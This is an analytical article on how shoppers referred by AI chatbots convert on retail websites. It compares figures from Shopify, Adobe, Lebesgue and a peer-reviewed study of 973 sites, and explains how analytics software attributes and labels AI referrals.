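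Shopify compares AI referrals with organic search alone. Adobe compares them with all other traffic, which includes organic search, paid search, email, social media and affiliates (websites and influencers that earn a commission on the sales they send). These channels can convert at very different rates, so the choice of baseline can greatly affect the result. The table uses an invented store as an example.

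| Source | Visits | Conversion rate | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 200 | 4% | 8 |
| Paid search | 300 | 3% | 9 |
| Organic search | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Social media | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| All non-AI traffic | 1,000 | 2.5% | 25 |

If this store's AI referrals convert at 3%, they beat organic search by 50% but non-AI traffic as a whole by only 20%. The lead over non-AI traffic can also grow without any change in the AI visitors. If social media sent another 1,000 visits at the same 1%, the non-AI rate would fall to 1.75% and the AI lead would rise to 71%.

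Shopify's 49% covers only visits that start on a product page, while Adobe mentions no limit on where a visit starts. Adobe's approach is more useful to a retailer that wants to know how the whole channel performs. The two companies also draw their data from different retailers. Most of the 100 largest US online retailers rely on Adobe Analytics, according to Adobe's *Cyber Monday Hits Record $14.25 Billion in Online Spending* (2025), whereas few of the largest North American retailers use Shopify.

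Like Shopify, Adobe has a commercial interest in its findings. Its reports on AI traffic also score how much of a retailer's website AI systems can read, and Adobe offers a tool that checks this. As von Hoffman pointed out in *AI traffic drives 83% more revenue per visit* (2026), the data don't show that more readable pages lead to more sales.

### From 38% worse to 90% better

| Period | AI conversion rate against non-AI traffic |
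|---|---|
| January 2025 | 49% lower |
| March 2025 | 38% lower |
| May 2025 | 22% lower |
| July 2025 | 23% lower |
| August 2025 | 9% lower |
| September 2025 | 5% higher |
| October 2025 | 16% higher |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% higher |
| March 2026 | 42% higher |
| May 2026 | 54% higher |
| July 2026 | 60% higher |
| September 2026 | 90% higher |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% higher |

All of these figures appear in Adobe's own publications except the one for September 2026, which Sugue and von Hoffman both attribute to Adobe. Adobe's *U.S. retailers see surge in AI traffic* (2026) gives the two March figures, and an Adobe (2025) post on holiday shopping gives those for August to October 2025. Adobe's release from the day after Cyber Monday 2025 had no conversion figure, so the 17% comes from the 2026 release.

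Coverage of the 90% figure compared it with August 2025, when AI referrals converted 9% worse. September 2025 is the fairer comparison. AI referrals were already converting 5% better by then, and their lead grew to 90% over the next twelve months.

Adobe's *AI-driven traffic surges across industries with retail experiencing biggest gains* (2026) reports that AI referrals converted 38% better than other traffic on Black Friday 2025, 54% better on Thanksgiving, and 31% better across November and December. The 38% figure for March 2025 is a separate measurement and was a deficit.

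AI referrals' conversion lead fell from 54% on Thanksgiving to 17% on Cyber Monday, four days later. Perhaps other traffic converts unusually well on Cyber Monday, when many people click through from a retailer's email to buy something they have already picked out. If that happens every year, the drop from 90% in September 2026 to 72% on Cyber Monday isn't evidence that AI referrals were getting worse. The 72% lead was more than four times the lead on the previous Cyber Monday.

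### Where Adobe's reports disagree

Adobe's early figures are less reliable. In March 2025 Adobe reported that AI traffic's conversion rate was 9% below that of other traffic, up from 43% below in July 2024. Three months later, a quarterly report by Adobe (2025) put the July 2024 gap at 91%. Then Adobe's *Generative AI-powered shopping rises* (2025) gave a gap of 49% for January 2025 and 38% for April, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 9% in between. Adobe may have changed which websites or AI tools it counted. Every version shows AI referrals converting at a lower rate than other traffic in early 2025, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

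Revenue per visit has a similar problem. According to Adobe's *Quarterly AI Traffic Report* (2026), a non-AI visit was worth 128% more than an AI visit in March 2025. Adobe's *Q3 AI Traffic Trends Report* (2026) and *AI Traffic Trends Report* (2026) give the same figure for May and July 2025. But in 2025 Adobe had reported that an AI visit was worth 30% less than a non-AI visit in May and 27% less in July, which makes a non-AI visit worth 43% and 37% more. The 128% figure probably describes March 2025 and was copied into the later reports. The 2025 reports are a better source for the earlier figures in a year-on-year comparison.

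### Did AI referrals improve, or did other traffic get worse?

AI referrals' lead over other traffic can grow because they convert better or because other traffic converts worse. In Adobe's travel data, AI referrals nearly caught up with other traffic, mostly because the conversion rate of other traffic fell. In July 2026 AI referrals to US travel sites converted only 1% worse than other traffic, which Adobe presented as a sign of AI's growing role in bookings. The same page reports that the AI conversion rate had risen 16% in a year while the non-AI rate had fallen 38%. If the non-AI rate had stayed the same, AI referrals would still have trailed by about 39%.

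Adobe did not report the changes in AI and non-AI conversion separately for retail. Its chart for the year to July 2025 showed AI conversion rising and non-AI conversion flat, so the early gains came from the rise in AI conversion. The later gains could have come from higher AI conversion or lower non-AI conversion.

In Adobe's data, the ratio of AI to non-AI conversion nearly doubled between May 2025 and May 2026, from 0.78 to 1.54. On Shopify, orders per AI visit barely changed over the year to the second quarter. Either non-AI conversion fell sharply at the retailers in Adobe's data, or AI referrals improved at large US retailers but not at Shopify's merchants. The second seems more likely given the size of the change, but both may have happened.

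The two companies agree better on the direction of change within 2026. AI-referred shoppers' conversion lead rose from 42% in March to 54% in May in Adobe's data, and from 49% in the first quarter to about 80% in the second in Shopify's. The ratio of AI conversion to the baseline rose 8% in Adobe's data and 21% in Shopify's. The increase Shopify reported was probably not just a quirk of its own records, though Adobe's data support a smaller one.

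Shopify's and Adobe's figures differ sharply for the Black Friday weekend, when Shopify's growth in AI visits jumped to 5.8-fold. Adobe found growth of 91% on Cyber Monday, not much above the 71% for September. If AI shopping in general had grown sharply that autumn, Adobe should have found a larger increase. This makes it more likely that Shopify's jump came from something particular to its platform, such as new connections to AI tools or a broader definition of AI channels.

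### What AI visitors did on the site

Adobe found that shoppers sent by AI tools were far more likely than other shoppers to use a desktop computer. Between November 2024 and February 2025, desktops accounted for 86% of AI traffic to US retail sites, compared with 34% of all visits. By July 2025, the desktop share of AI traffic had fallen to 74%.

At Littledata's conversion rates for computers and phones, traffic that is 74% desktop would convert 19% better than traffic that is 34% desktop, even if the visitors were otherwise identical. If those shares still held in 2026, adjusting for device would cut the lead Adobe measured for AI traffic from 42% to about 19% in March and from 90% to about 59% in September. The real adjustment is probably smaller, since AI users were moving to phones, but device could still explain a substantial part of the lead. Adjusting for device would also make the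 early results look even worse for AI referrals, which trailed despite their larger share of desktop visitors.

Adobe found that in July 2026 AI visitors spent 59% more time on the site than other visitors and viewed 22% more pages. On Cyber Monday they spent 94% more time and viewed 47% more pages. This seems inconsistent with journey compression, because someone who has finished comparing products in ChatGPT should need less time and fewer pages in the store.

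AI visitors view more pages on average partly because fewer of them leave immediately. About 27% of other visitors to a retail site do so, against 17% to 20% of AI visitors. But if the AI rate is 18%, this explains at most a 12% difference in pages viewed. The rest of the difference comes from AI visitors who stay, who view more pages than other visitors who stay. Some of that may be another effect of using a computer. The AI conversation may also leave people with a shortlist rather than a decision, so they finish comparing products in the store.

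Cart additions give a rough idea of where in the shopping process AI visitors' lead arises. In September 2026, AI visitors added products to their carts at a 53% higher rate than other visitors and converted 90% better, so those who had filled a cart must have been about 24% more likely to buy (1.90 ÷ 1.53). On Cyber Monday the cart lead was 67% and the conversion lead 72%, so AI visitors with full carts were only about 3% more likely to buy, perhaps because few people fill a cart that day without intending to buy.

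Adobe's March 2025 report also partly supports Shopify's claim that AI referrals do best with goods that people research. AI referrals converted best in electronics and jewellery and worst in clothing, home goods and grocery. Adobe published this 17 months before Shopify split its categories into spec-led and taste-led, so the two groupings were not fitted to the same data. But jewellery doesn't fit Shopify's claim, because most people choose it by taste. Adobe also ranked categories by the conversion rate of AI referrals, not by their lead over other traffic, so the ranking partly reflects how readily people buy those goods from any source.

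### Are orders from AI referrals larger?

Adobe did not publish the average order value for AI referrals in these comparisons, but dividing AI's relative revenue per visit (Adobe's name for revenue per session) by its relative conversion rate gives the relative size of its orders. In March 2026, for example, revenue per visit was 37% higher for AI referrals and conversion was 42% higher, so AI orders were about 4% smaller (1.37 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 0.96).

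| Period | Revenue per visit, AI ÷ non-AI | Conversion rate, AI ÷ non-AI | Order size of AI referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 10% smaller |
| July 2025 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 5% smaller |
| October 2025 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 7% smaller |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 15% larger |
| March 2026 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 4% smaller |
| May 2026 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1% smaller |
| July 2026 | 1.53 | 1.60 | 4% smaller |
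| September 2026 | 1.83 | 1.90 | 4% smaller |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 18% larger |

The October revenue figure comes from SGB Online, which summarised Adobe's monthly data. The calculation treats each converting visit as one order, and rounding could shift the results by about a percentage point.

Orders from AI referrals were slightly smaller than other orders in every ordinary month, but clearly larger on both Cyber Mondays. This may be because of what people buy. On Cyber Monday 2025, shoppers used AI tools most for video games, appliances, electronics, toys and personal care products, according to Adobe, and several of those are expensive. In data from Adobe's June 2025 report, the average electronics order is about four times the size of the average order for clothing and shoes.

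Electronics also had the highest share of AI visits among retail categories in that report. This should raise the average value of AI orders all year, yet they were still smaller in normal months. So people sent by AI tools may well spend less per order than other shoppers within the same category.

Shopify's finding that AI orders were 14% larger than orders from organic search doesn't contradict this, because organic search is only one source of non-AI orders. Suppose the average order is $100 from organic search and $114 from AI. For AI orders to be 4% smaller than non-AI orders overall, the average non-AI order would have to be about $119. That would happen if a quarter of non-AI orders came from organic search and the rest averaged $125. Email and affiliates would have to bring in noticeably larger orders than search does, which is possible but seems unlikely. The difference in retailers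 probably explains part of the gap, and Shopify's restriction to product pages may too.

In Adobe's data, visitors sent by AI tools bring in more revenue per visit because more of them buy, not because their orders are larger. Shopify's two figures together imply 70% more revenue per visit in the first quarter of 2026, compared with Adobe's figure of 37% for March.

### Lebesgue's much larger gap

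Lebesgue, a marketing analytics company, published a much larger result in April 2026. Across more than 35,000 sellers on Shopify, AI referrals converted at 3.6% and visits from Google search at 1.23%, as InternetRetailing reported in *AI referrals deliver almost three times the conversion rate of traditional search* (2026). That is a 193% lead, about four times the 49% Shopify found on the same platform.

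One likely reason is how Lebesgue treated searches for a brand's name. These converted at 3.65%, about the same as AI referrals, according to eCommerceNews' *AI referrals convert nearly three times better than search* (2026). If the 1.23% search rate leaves them out, it covers only the searchers least likely to buy. If they made up 30% of search visits, including them would raise the search rate to 1.96% and cut the AI lead to 84%.

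Lebesgue divided total revenue by the number of sessions and found that AI referrals brought in about 30% more per session than search. Since AI referrals converted at nearly three times the rate of search, the average AI order would have to be 56% smaller than the average search order (1.30 ÷ 2.93 = 0.44). Neither Shopify's nor Adobe's data shows a gap close to that size.

The two results may rest on different kinds of average. For example, if a small seller gets two orders from 20 AI visits and a large one gets 150 orders from 10,000, their conversion rates are 10% and 1.5%, which average 5.75%. Pooling their orders and visits gives a rate of about 1.5%. If Lebesgue averaged the sellers' conversion rates but pooled their revenue, a few chance AI sales at small sellers could have raised the conversion figure while barely changing the revenue figure. That is a guess, but until something explains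 the mismatch, the 3.6% is a poor guide to what a typical store should expect.

In TechRadar's *Why AI recommendations are becoming ecommerce’s most valuable source of traffic*, Lebesgue's founder went further, comparing the effect of an AI recommendation to that of a recommendation from a friend who knows your tastes, but a difference between two conversion rates can't show that the recommendation persuaded anyone.

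### The small studies of 2025

Earlier results varied. Visibility Labs, a marketing firm, analysed 94 online stores throughout 2025 and found that visits from ChatGPT converted at 1.81%, against 1.39% for organic search excluding brand-name searches. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ecommerce traffic converts 31% higher than non-branded organic search* adds that ChatGPT orders were smaller on average, the opposite of what Shopify later found, and brought in only 1.5% as much revenue as organic search. Adobe found that AI referrals converted worse than other traffic for most of 2025, but its baseline included email, which made it much harder to beat than non-branded search.

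The marketing agency Seer Interactive reported in *The AI Search Landscape, Beyond the SEO VS GEO Hype* that 15.9% of its clients' visits from Perplexity converted, compared with 9.77% of those from organic search. Those rates are several times higher than an ordinary store's. Seer's clients include healthcare and business services companies, where a "conversion" may well be a completed form or a booked appointment rather than a purchase. Another Seer study, *6 Learnings, 1 site*, covered a single client. A peer-reviewed study, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, reached the opposite conclusion to Seer's.

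## The peer-reviewed study that found the opposite

Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, two marketing researchers in Germany, found that visits from ChatGPT converted slightly worse than visits from organic search. Their study, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, appeared in the journal Marketing Science on 21 April 2026, three weeks before Risley's post. But its data end on 2 August 2025, five months before the start of the quarter that Risley analysed.

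Kaiser and Schulze cite conflicting earlier findings. In a study of 100 websites by the analytics company ThoughtMetric, AI referrals converted at 6.7% and organic search at 3.9%. In Adobe's report of March 2025, AI traffic converted at a lower rate than other traffic.

### Who supplied the data

The study covers 973 e-commerce websites over 12 months, starting in late July 2024. ChatGPT began linking to online stores that August. The websites took in $20.6 billion from 10.5 billion visits, recorded in Google Analytics. Visits from ChatGPT led to 50,251 purchases, and visits from the other channels led to about 164 million.

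Even at the end of the year, ChatGPT sent less than 0.2% of visits, and Google's organic search sent about 200 times as many. ChatGPT accounted for more than 90% of visits from AI tools, so the main analysis leaves the others out.

Kaiser and Schulze ran that analysis on the last six months, from February to early August 2025, when most of the ChatGPT visits took place. It includes 44,437 purchases by visitors from ChatGPT, fewer than two per website per week. Those purchases brought in about five cents of every $100 the websites earned.

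Grips Intelligence, a company that sells market data, gave the researchers access to the websites' Google Analytics accounts. Kaiser works for Grips, as the paper discloses, and University of Hamburg Business School's *ChatGPT redirects to e-commerce websites* (2025) gives his position as Director of Data Science. According to the paper's declaration, Grips supplied the data and computing free of charge, did not commission the study, and had no part in designing it, interpreting the results or approving the manuscript. Grips also has no interest, according to the declaration, in making any platform look better or worse. That claim comes from the paper's own authors, including Kaiser, but Grips does seem to have less at stake in the result than Shopify.

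### How the model compares channels

Kaiser and Schulze grouped visits by website, week, device and channel. One data point might be all the visits that ChatGPT sent to one furniture store from desktop computers in one week. They then used a regression, a statistical model that splits the differences between data points into separate effects:

log-odds of a purchase = channel effect + website effect + device effect + month effect

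The website effect accounts for whatever makes a site convert well or badly with all its visitors, such as its prices or reputation. The device effect accounts for differences between computers and phones, and the month effect for seasonal differences. The remaining channel effect is roughly the difference in conversion between ChatGPT visits and organic search visits to the same website, on the same kind of device, in the same month.

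Shopify published no such adjustment. In the earlier example of Store A and Store B, this model would show no difference between the two channels.

The conversion model also gives more weight to data points with more visits. Without that weighting, a week in which ChatGPT sent four visitors and one bought something, a 25% conversion rate, would count as much as a week with 5,000 visits. Data points with so few visits are common, and more than half of those for ChatGPT contain no purchases.

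### Organic search came out slightly ahead

The channel effect for organic search was 0.121 higher than the one for ChatGPT, measured in log-odds. The odds are the chance of a purchase divided by the chance of no purchase. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of 0.121 gives about 1.13, so the odds of a purchase were 13% higher for organic search. When few visits end in a purchase, the odds nearly equal the conversion rate. If 2% of ChatGPT visits converted, about 2.25% of organic search visits would.

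Turned around, ChatGPT referrals converted about 11% worse than organic search (1 ÷ 1.13 = 0.89), whereas Shopify later found AI referrals 49% ahead.

The table shows how each channel compared with ChatGPT.

| Channel | Odds of a purchase | Average order value | Revenue per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | 86% higher | $24.70 higher | $3.57 higher |
| Paid search | 45% higher | No significant difference | $1.95 higher |
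| Other | 44% higher | No significant difference | $2.19 higher |
| Direct | 33% higher | $13.50 higher | $3.07 higher |
| Email | 32% higher | $10.50 higher | $2.69 higher |
| Referral (links on other websites) | 24% higher | $12.60 higher | $1.61 higher |
| Organic search | 13% higher | No significant difference | $1.01 higher |
| Paid social | 53% lower | No significant difference | $0.72 lower |

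Organic search's 13% lead over ChatGPT was the smallest among the seven channels that beat it, and the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 26%. Digiday, reporting on an earlier draft, wrote that ChatGPT traffic "converts far worse" than channels such as Google Search. That is a fair description of the gap with affiliates, but it overstates the gap with organic search. PPC Land, a digital advertising news site, reported the same 13% from the October 2025 draft, so peer review did not change this result.

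Organic search orders were $1.83 larger than ChatGPT orders, with a margin of error of about $6 either way, so the study found no clear difference. At the end of that range most favorable to ChatGPT, its orders would be about $4 larger. Shopify's 14% lead would be about $17 on an order of $124, the study's average across all channels, and a lead that size almost certainly didn't exist within these websites in 2025.

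The study's raw totals look more like Shopify's result. Dividing revenue by purchases gives an average of $137 for ChatGPT orders, 11% more than the $124 for all channels, a broader baseline than organic search. The gap is probably there because ChatGPT sent a larger share of its visitors to websites that sell expensive things. Shopify's 14% could have the same cause, because Shopify did not compare orders within the same store.

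ChatGPT visits clearly brought in less revenue than organic search visits, but a retailer shouldn't expect to lose a dollar on every visit that comes from ChatGPT instead of Google. If organic search converts 13% better and its orders are about the same size, a lead of $1.01 per session means that a ChatGPT visit was worth about $8. In the raw totals it was worth $1.47, against $1.82 for an organic visit, a gap of 35 cents. The revenue model weights each data point relative to its own website, which probably gives small sites with high revenue per visit much more influence than they have in the totals.

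ChatGPT visitors also stayed about 15 seconds less than organic search visitors and viewed about half a page less. This fits journey compression better than Adobe's data, which showed AI visitors staying longer and viewing more pages than others. The results may differ partly because Kaiser and Schulze adjusted for device and Adobe did not. But the shorter visits did not convert better, which is inconsistent with Shopify's explanation.

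### The gap with organic search is the least certain result

Kaiser and Schulze repeated the analysis in 12 other ways to see whether their choices had produced the result. ChatGPT remained behind every channel except paid social in nearly all of them. The difference from organic search was less stable. It lost statistical significance in five versions:

- grouping the data by month instead of by week
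- dropping data points with fewer than 100 sessions
- keeping only the quarter of websites with the most ChatGPT visits
- adding visits from ChatGPT's mobile app
- using only the last three months

In a sixth version, which dropped data points with fewer than 1,000 sessions, ChatGPT did better than organic search, but not significantly. Organic search's lead held up in the other six, including one that grouped ChatGPT with Perplexity, Gemini and other AI tools.

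Some of this is due to lost data, because a smaller sample has a wider margin of error. But three of the versions in which the gap faded or reversed concentrate on websites and weeks with many ChatGPT visits. Perhaps ChatGPT sends more people to the sites where they are more likely to buy. The three-month result is simpler to explain, because ChatGPT referrals were improving.

A safer conclusion is that ChatGPT referrals converted about as well as organic search, or slightly worse, in mid-2025. That is still far below the 49% advantage Shopify reported.

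### Conversion rose while orders shrank

The study's published totals cover the last 12, six and three months. Subtracting one from another gives three consecutive periods.

| Period | ChatGPT sessions | Conversion rate | Average order value | Revenue per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2024 to 1 February 2025 | 0.77 million | 0.76% | $152 | $1.15 |
| 2 February to 26 April 2025 | 1.21 million | 0.89% | $138 | $1.23 |
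| 27 April to 2 August 2025 | 2.94 million | 1.14% | $136 | $1.56 |

From the first period to the last, the conversion rate rose by about half and the average order value fell by 10%, so revenue per session rose by 35%. These are raw totals, and some of the change could come from ChatGPT linking to different websites. Kaiser and Schulze's regressions with a time trend show the same pattern, while the other channels stayed fairly stable apart from a seasonal peak in November and December.

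Kaiser and Schulze ask whether conversion rose only because ChatGPT users bought cheaper things, which take less deliberation. A 10% drop in order value seems too small to explain a 50% rise in conversion, so cheaper purchases are probably only part of the reason. They also suggest that AI makes people more aware of cheaper alternatives, or that shoppers who know exactly what they want browse less and add fewer extras.

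They then used four models to project the trends 12 months ahead, to about August 2026. In three of them, ChatGPT's conversion rate approached that of organic search without reaching it. The plain linear model was the exception because it assumes a steady rise in log-odds. At low conversion rates, this amounts to steady percentage growth, so the forecast keeps accelerating. Kaiser told the University of Hamburg Business School in November 2025 that the forecasts "do not anticipate complete parity" with organic Google search within a year.

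No one has published newer figures for the same 973 websites. If AI referrals overtook other traffic on those sites that autumn, as they did for the retailers in Adobe's data, the three cautious models were wrong within months. Kaiser and Schulze had warned that this could happen if AI companies redesigned their shopping features or added a checkout.

### Complex products and experienced users

ChatGPT did better on some websites than on others. Kaiser and Schulze had three AI models (Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) rate the website categories by how complex their products are. The models rated vehicles, finance, heavy industry, and business and consumer services as complex, and categories such as sports, arts and entertainment, and news as simple.

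On websites with complex products, ChatGPT traffic converted better than organic search, direct, email, referral and paid social traffic. Revenue per session from ChatGPT came close to that from organic and paid search. ChatGPT's share of traffic was 4.6 times as high on these websites as on the others. Schulze concluded in Frankfurt School's *New study* (2026) that ChatGPT can already create value for complex products by structuring information and making alternatives easier to compare.

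Shopify later found a similar pattern, with the AI lead largest in goods people compare by specification. But the two groupings overlap less than they seem to. Shopify's examples are goods such as car seats, while the study's complex categories include law, finance and recruitment. Every conversion in the study is a payment, but paying a job site may be a very different decision from buying a monitor. Kaiser and Schulze acknowledge that such differences could account for part of the result.

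The second split is by how well visitors use AI tools. The researchers had no direct measure of this, so for each website they used the share of visitors whom Google classes as technology enthusiasts and the visitors' average age as proxies. ChatGPT's share of traffic was 3.8 times as high on the websites with the most enthusiasts as on those with the fewest, and 5.5 times as high on websites with younger visitors.

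On both groups of websites, ChatGPT referrals converted better than organic search, but their orders were smaller relative to other channels. The same combination developed over time. Kaiser and Schulze infer that people were learning to shop with ChatGPT, and that the combination appeared early on websites with practised users and would later appear elsewhere.

That is plausible, but both measures describe a website's whole audience. Someone who reaches a gardening site from ChatGPT may be much younger than its average visitor. The researchers couldn't separate customers by channel in their data, so they couldn't check whether the enthusiasts were the ones clicking through from ChatGPT. Websites popular with young people may also sell things that are easier to recommend.

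### Why Shopify's result was different

ChatGPT referrals' conversion rate relative to organic search would have to rise about 1.7-fold (1.49 ÷ 0.89) to go from 11% behind to 49% ahead. The two analyses differ in several ways that could contribute to this gap.

| | Study of 973 websites | Shopify's first-quarter figures |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February to early August 2025 | January to March 2026 |
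| AI tools | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and others |
| Landing pages | All | Product pages only |
| Adjustments | Website, device and month | None published |
| Stores | Mostly large, in many countries | Shopify merchants |
| AI conversion against organic search | 11% lower | 49% higher |

The choice of AI tools matters least. ChatGPT dominated AI traffic in 2025, and adding the other tools did not remove its deficit.

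The difference in dates could fully explain the opposite results. Based on Shopify's growth figures, AI referrals would have converted at about 0.93 times the organic rate in early 2025, if organic conversion and the mix of landing pages stayed the same. That is close to the 0.89 that Kaiser and Schulze found and well within their margin of error.

Extending the study's trend gives a similar result. ChatGPT's conversion rate in the last three months was 7% above its average for the main six months, which would put it about 5% behind organic search. If it had then risen by half in the eight months to mid-February 2026, as it had over the previous seven or eight months, it would have been about 42% ahead. A trend this short could easily have levelled off, so the calculation shows only that the change was possible at that pace.

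Adobe's data, from a separate set of retailers, agree with the study for the period both cover. Overall, ChatGPT referrals in the study converted at 1.07%, 31% below the 1.54% rate for all visits. In Adobe's data for March, May and July 2025, the conversion rate for AI referrals was 22% to 38% below that of other traffic. In Adobe's later data, AI referrals converted at a higher rate than other traffic.

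The change also has a plausible explanation. According to PPC Land, the 2025 draft suggested that ChatGPT lacked features retailers need, such as complete product catalogues, current prices and reliable links to product pages. AI companies and Shopify worked on these features in the following months.

Shopify's second-quarter figures are harder to fit into this account because they seem to show AI referrals far ahead on Shopify as early as spring 2025. Kaiser and Schulze found no significant difference between ChatGPT and organic search over almost the same months. Either Shopify's stores were already different from those in the study, or something in Shopify's figures changed between the two years.

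**The landing pages** could also explain the reversal, but only if organic visits convert better when they start away from product pages. That was the case in the earlier example, where AI referrals were 49% ahead on product pages but 12% behind overall. This can't be tested because neither Shopify nor Kaiser and Schulze published conversion by landing page for both channels. Adobe's comparison includes all landing pages and still showed a large AI lead in 2026, so the AI lead Shopify found is less likely to depend on leaving most of them out.

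Kaiser and Schulze report that the gaps between ChatGPT and the other channels were wider before they adjusted for anything, so the adjustments did not create ChatGPT's deficit. In their totals, organic search earned $1.82 per session. If its average order was $124, about 1.47% of its visits converted. ChatGPT's 1.07% would be 27% below that, compared with 11% after adjustment. ChatGPT seems to have sent many people to websites where few visitors buy, perhaps because expensive or complicated products take longer to choose.

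Adjusting Shopify's figures could still reduce AI referrals' lead. Shopify's merchants are much more alike than the websites in the study, which range from job boards to clothing stores, but AI tools might favour the stores that convert better. Device probably matters too. Adobe found in July 2025 that AI visitors used computers more often than other visitors did. If the difference were the same at Shopify stores, and Littledata's conversion rates applied, adjusting for device would cut the lead from 49% to about 25%.

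The two sets of stores differ greatly in size. The 973 websites averaged about $21 million in revenue over the year. Shopify's merchants sold $119.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they average less than $240,000 a year each, even if "millions of merchants" means only two million. The gap is smaller in Shopify's conversion comparison, because its busiest stores supply most of the visits.

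Website size seems to affect the result. Kaiser and Schulze found that ChatGPT fell further behind on the quarter of websites with the most sales. According to PPC Land, they also suggested in the draft that AI tools may favour smaller websites. A shopper who finds an unfamiliar brand through ChatGPT may buy straight away, since there is little other reason to visit the store. Many of a large retailer's organic visitors searched for it by name and were going to buy anyway. This difference could have put AI referrals ahead on Shopify before they caught up elsewhere, which would also fit the second-quarter figures. Shopify could check by comparing merchants of different sizes, but it has not published such a comparison.

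Timing is the best supported of these explanations, because two other sets of figures show AI referrals improving enough to explain the gap. It probably isn't the only one. Differences in stores and landing pages may have added to the lead Shopify found, but the published data don't show how much each factor contributed.

The study's findings for 2025 and Shopify's figure for 2026 can therefore both be correct. The announcements made the difference in years easy to miss. In June 2026, the Frankfurt School wrote in the present tense that ChatGPT "does not yet match most traditional channels", although the data were almost a year old.

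Running the same model on the same websites for 2026 would show how much had changed with time alone. The new analysis would have to separate unpaid links from advertisements, which ChatGPT did not carry during the study, because counting them together could make ChatGPT's recommendations look less effective than they are. In early results, visits from the ads earned 89 cents per session, against $2.45 for paid Google search, according to *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026). *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* (Southern, 2026) reported that most advertisers saw no sales from ChatGPT ads in US traffic.

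## What gets counted as an AI referral

A visit counts as an AI referral only if the store's software detects that the visitor came from an AI tool. Often it doesn't, and it usually counts clicks from Google's AI answers as organic search. These errors affect the data from Shopify, Adobe, and Kaiser and Schulze, some in AI's favour and some against it.

### How software labels a visit

When someone clicks a link, the browser normally sends the new site the address of the site that held the link, called the referrer. If a shopper clicks a link to a desk on ChatGPT's website, the store's software receives "chatgpt.com" along with the request for the page, looks it up in a list of known sites and assigns the visit to a channel.

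ChatGPT also adds the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to its links, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, a help page for website owners. The tag is part of the web address, so it still identifies the source when the referrer is missing, as can happen with clicks from phone apps. But if a shopper texts the tagged address to a friend, the friend's visit may also count as coming from ChatGPT.

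Analytics software labels a visit "direct" when it has neither a referrer nor a tag. The category therefore includes visits the software couldn't trace, as well as visits from people who typed the address or used a bookmark.

Better labelling can make AI traffic appear to grow faster than it did. Until June 2025, some ChatGPT links, in a section called "More", had no tracking tag, so clicks on them appeared as direct visits, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT adds UTM parameters to more links for better analytics tracking*. Shopify's growth figures for early 2026 are measured against early 2025, when these links were still untagged. If a quarter of AI clicks went unlabelled then and none did a year later, an eightfold rise in recorded AI visits would reflect only a sixfold rise in actual visits.

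Google Analytics had no separate channel for AI tools until 13 May 2026, when Google (2026) added one called AI Assistant. Search Engine Journal reported that visits from chatbots had previously gone into the Referral channel by default, along with visits from blogs and news sites. A retailer who compares reports from April and June may therefore see AI traffic only in June, even if chatbots were already sending visitors in April.

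The new channel can also miss visits from AI tools. Google Analytics assigns a visit to this channel when the referrer matches a known AI assistant, according to Google's *Default channel group*. Read literally, the rules label a visit with ChatGPT's tag but no referrer "Unassigned", because it fits none of the named channels.

### When the shopper comes back another way

A shopper might ask ChatGPT for a standing desk on Monday and buy the recommended desk on Thursday. The table shows which channel gets credit for the sale, depending on how the shopper reaches the store. Last-click attribution credits the channel of the final visit. Last non-direct click, the default in Shopify's marketing reports, ignores direct visits and credits the channel of the most recent non-direct click.

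| Monday | Thursday | Last click | Last non-direct click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks the link in ChatGPT | Clicks it again and buys | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Clicks the link in ChatGPT | Types the store's address and buys | Direct | ChatGPT |
| Clicks the link in ChatGPT | Searches for the store on Google and buys | Organic search | Organic search |
| Reads the answer only | Searches for the store on Google and buys | Organic search | Organic search |
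| Reads the answer only | Types the store's address and buys | Direct | Direct |

In the last two rows, ChatGPT gets no credit under any rule, because the shopper never clicked a link there. Shopify's *Measuring marketing performance* describes five rules, including one that credits the first click and one that divides credit equally, and all of them require a click.

Shopify can also miss an AI referral when a shopper clicks a link from an AI tool on one device and buys on another. It identifies visitors by cookies, small files stored on each device, so one person's phone and laptop look like two people. Shopify can sometimes connect them, for example when a shopper leaves an email address on the phone and later opens the store's email on the laptop. If the shopper only looked at a product on the phone, Shopify has much less information to match.

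In its conversion rate, Shopify credits a purchase to the visit in which it happened, which amounts to last-click attribution. Google Analytics keeps the earlier source when someone returns to a site directly, as Adobe's *Google Analytics and UTM Attribution* explains. This difference could partly explain why Shopify's results disagree with those of Kaiser and Schulze, whose data come from Google Analytics.

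Suppose 100 people reach a store from search. Two buy immediately, and a third comes back later by typing the address and buys. Shopify's method gives search a conversion rate of 2%. Google Analytics counts the later visit as search too, so the rate is three purchases in 101 visits, or about 3%. If 100 people come from AI tools and three buy immediately, AI is 50% ahead by Shopify's method but about level with search in Google Analytics. The effect depends on search shoppers returning directly to buy more often than AI users do. That would fit Risley's account of long search journeys, but neither Shopify nor the study published how often shoppers return this way.

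Kaiser and Schulze warn in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* that last-click attribution understates the contribution of channels people use mainly to discover products, and they expect this to apply to ChatGPT. But it could also overstate ChatGPT's contribution. If a shopper finds a desk through Google, asks ChatGPT whether it's any good and then clicks the link there, the visit counts as an AI referral.

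### Google's AI answers count as search

Google Analytics counts clicks from AI Overviews and from AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, as organic search and excludes them from its AI Assistant channel. Similarly, according to Microsoft's *AIPlatform and PaidAIPlatform*, the company's analytics tool, Clarity, counts visits from the standalone websites of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity as AI referrals but leaves out visits from AI features built into search engines.

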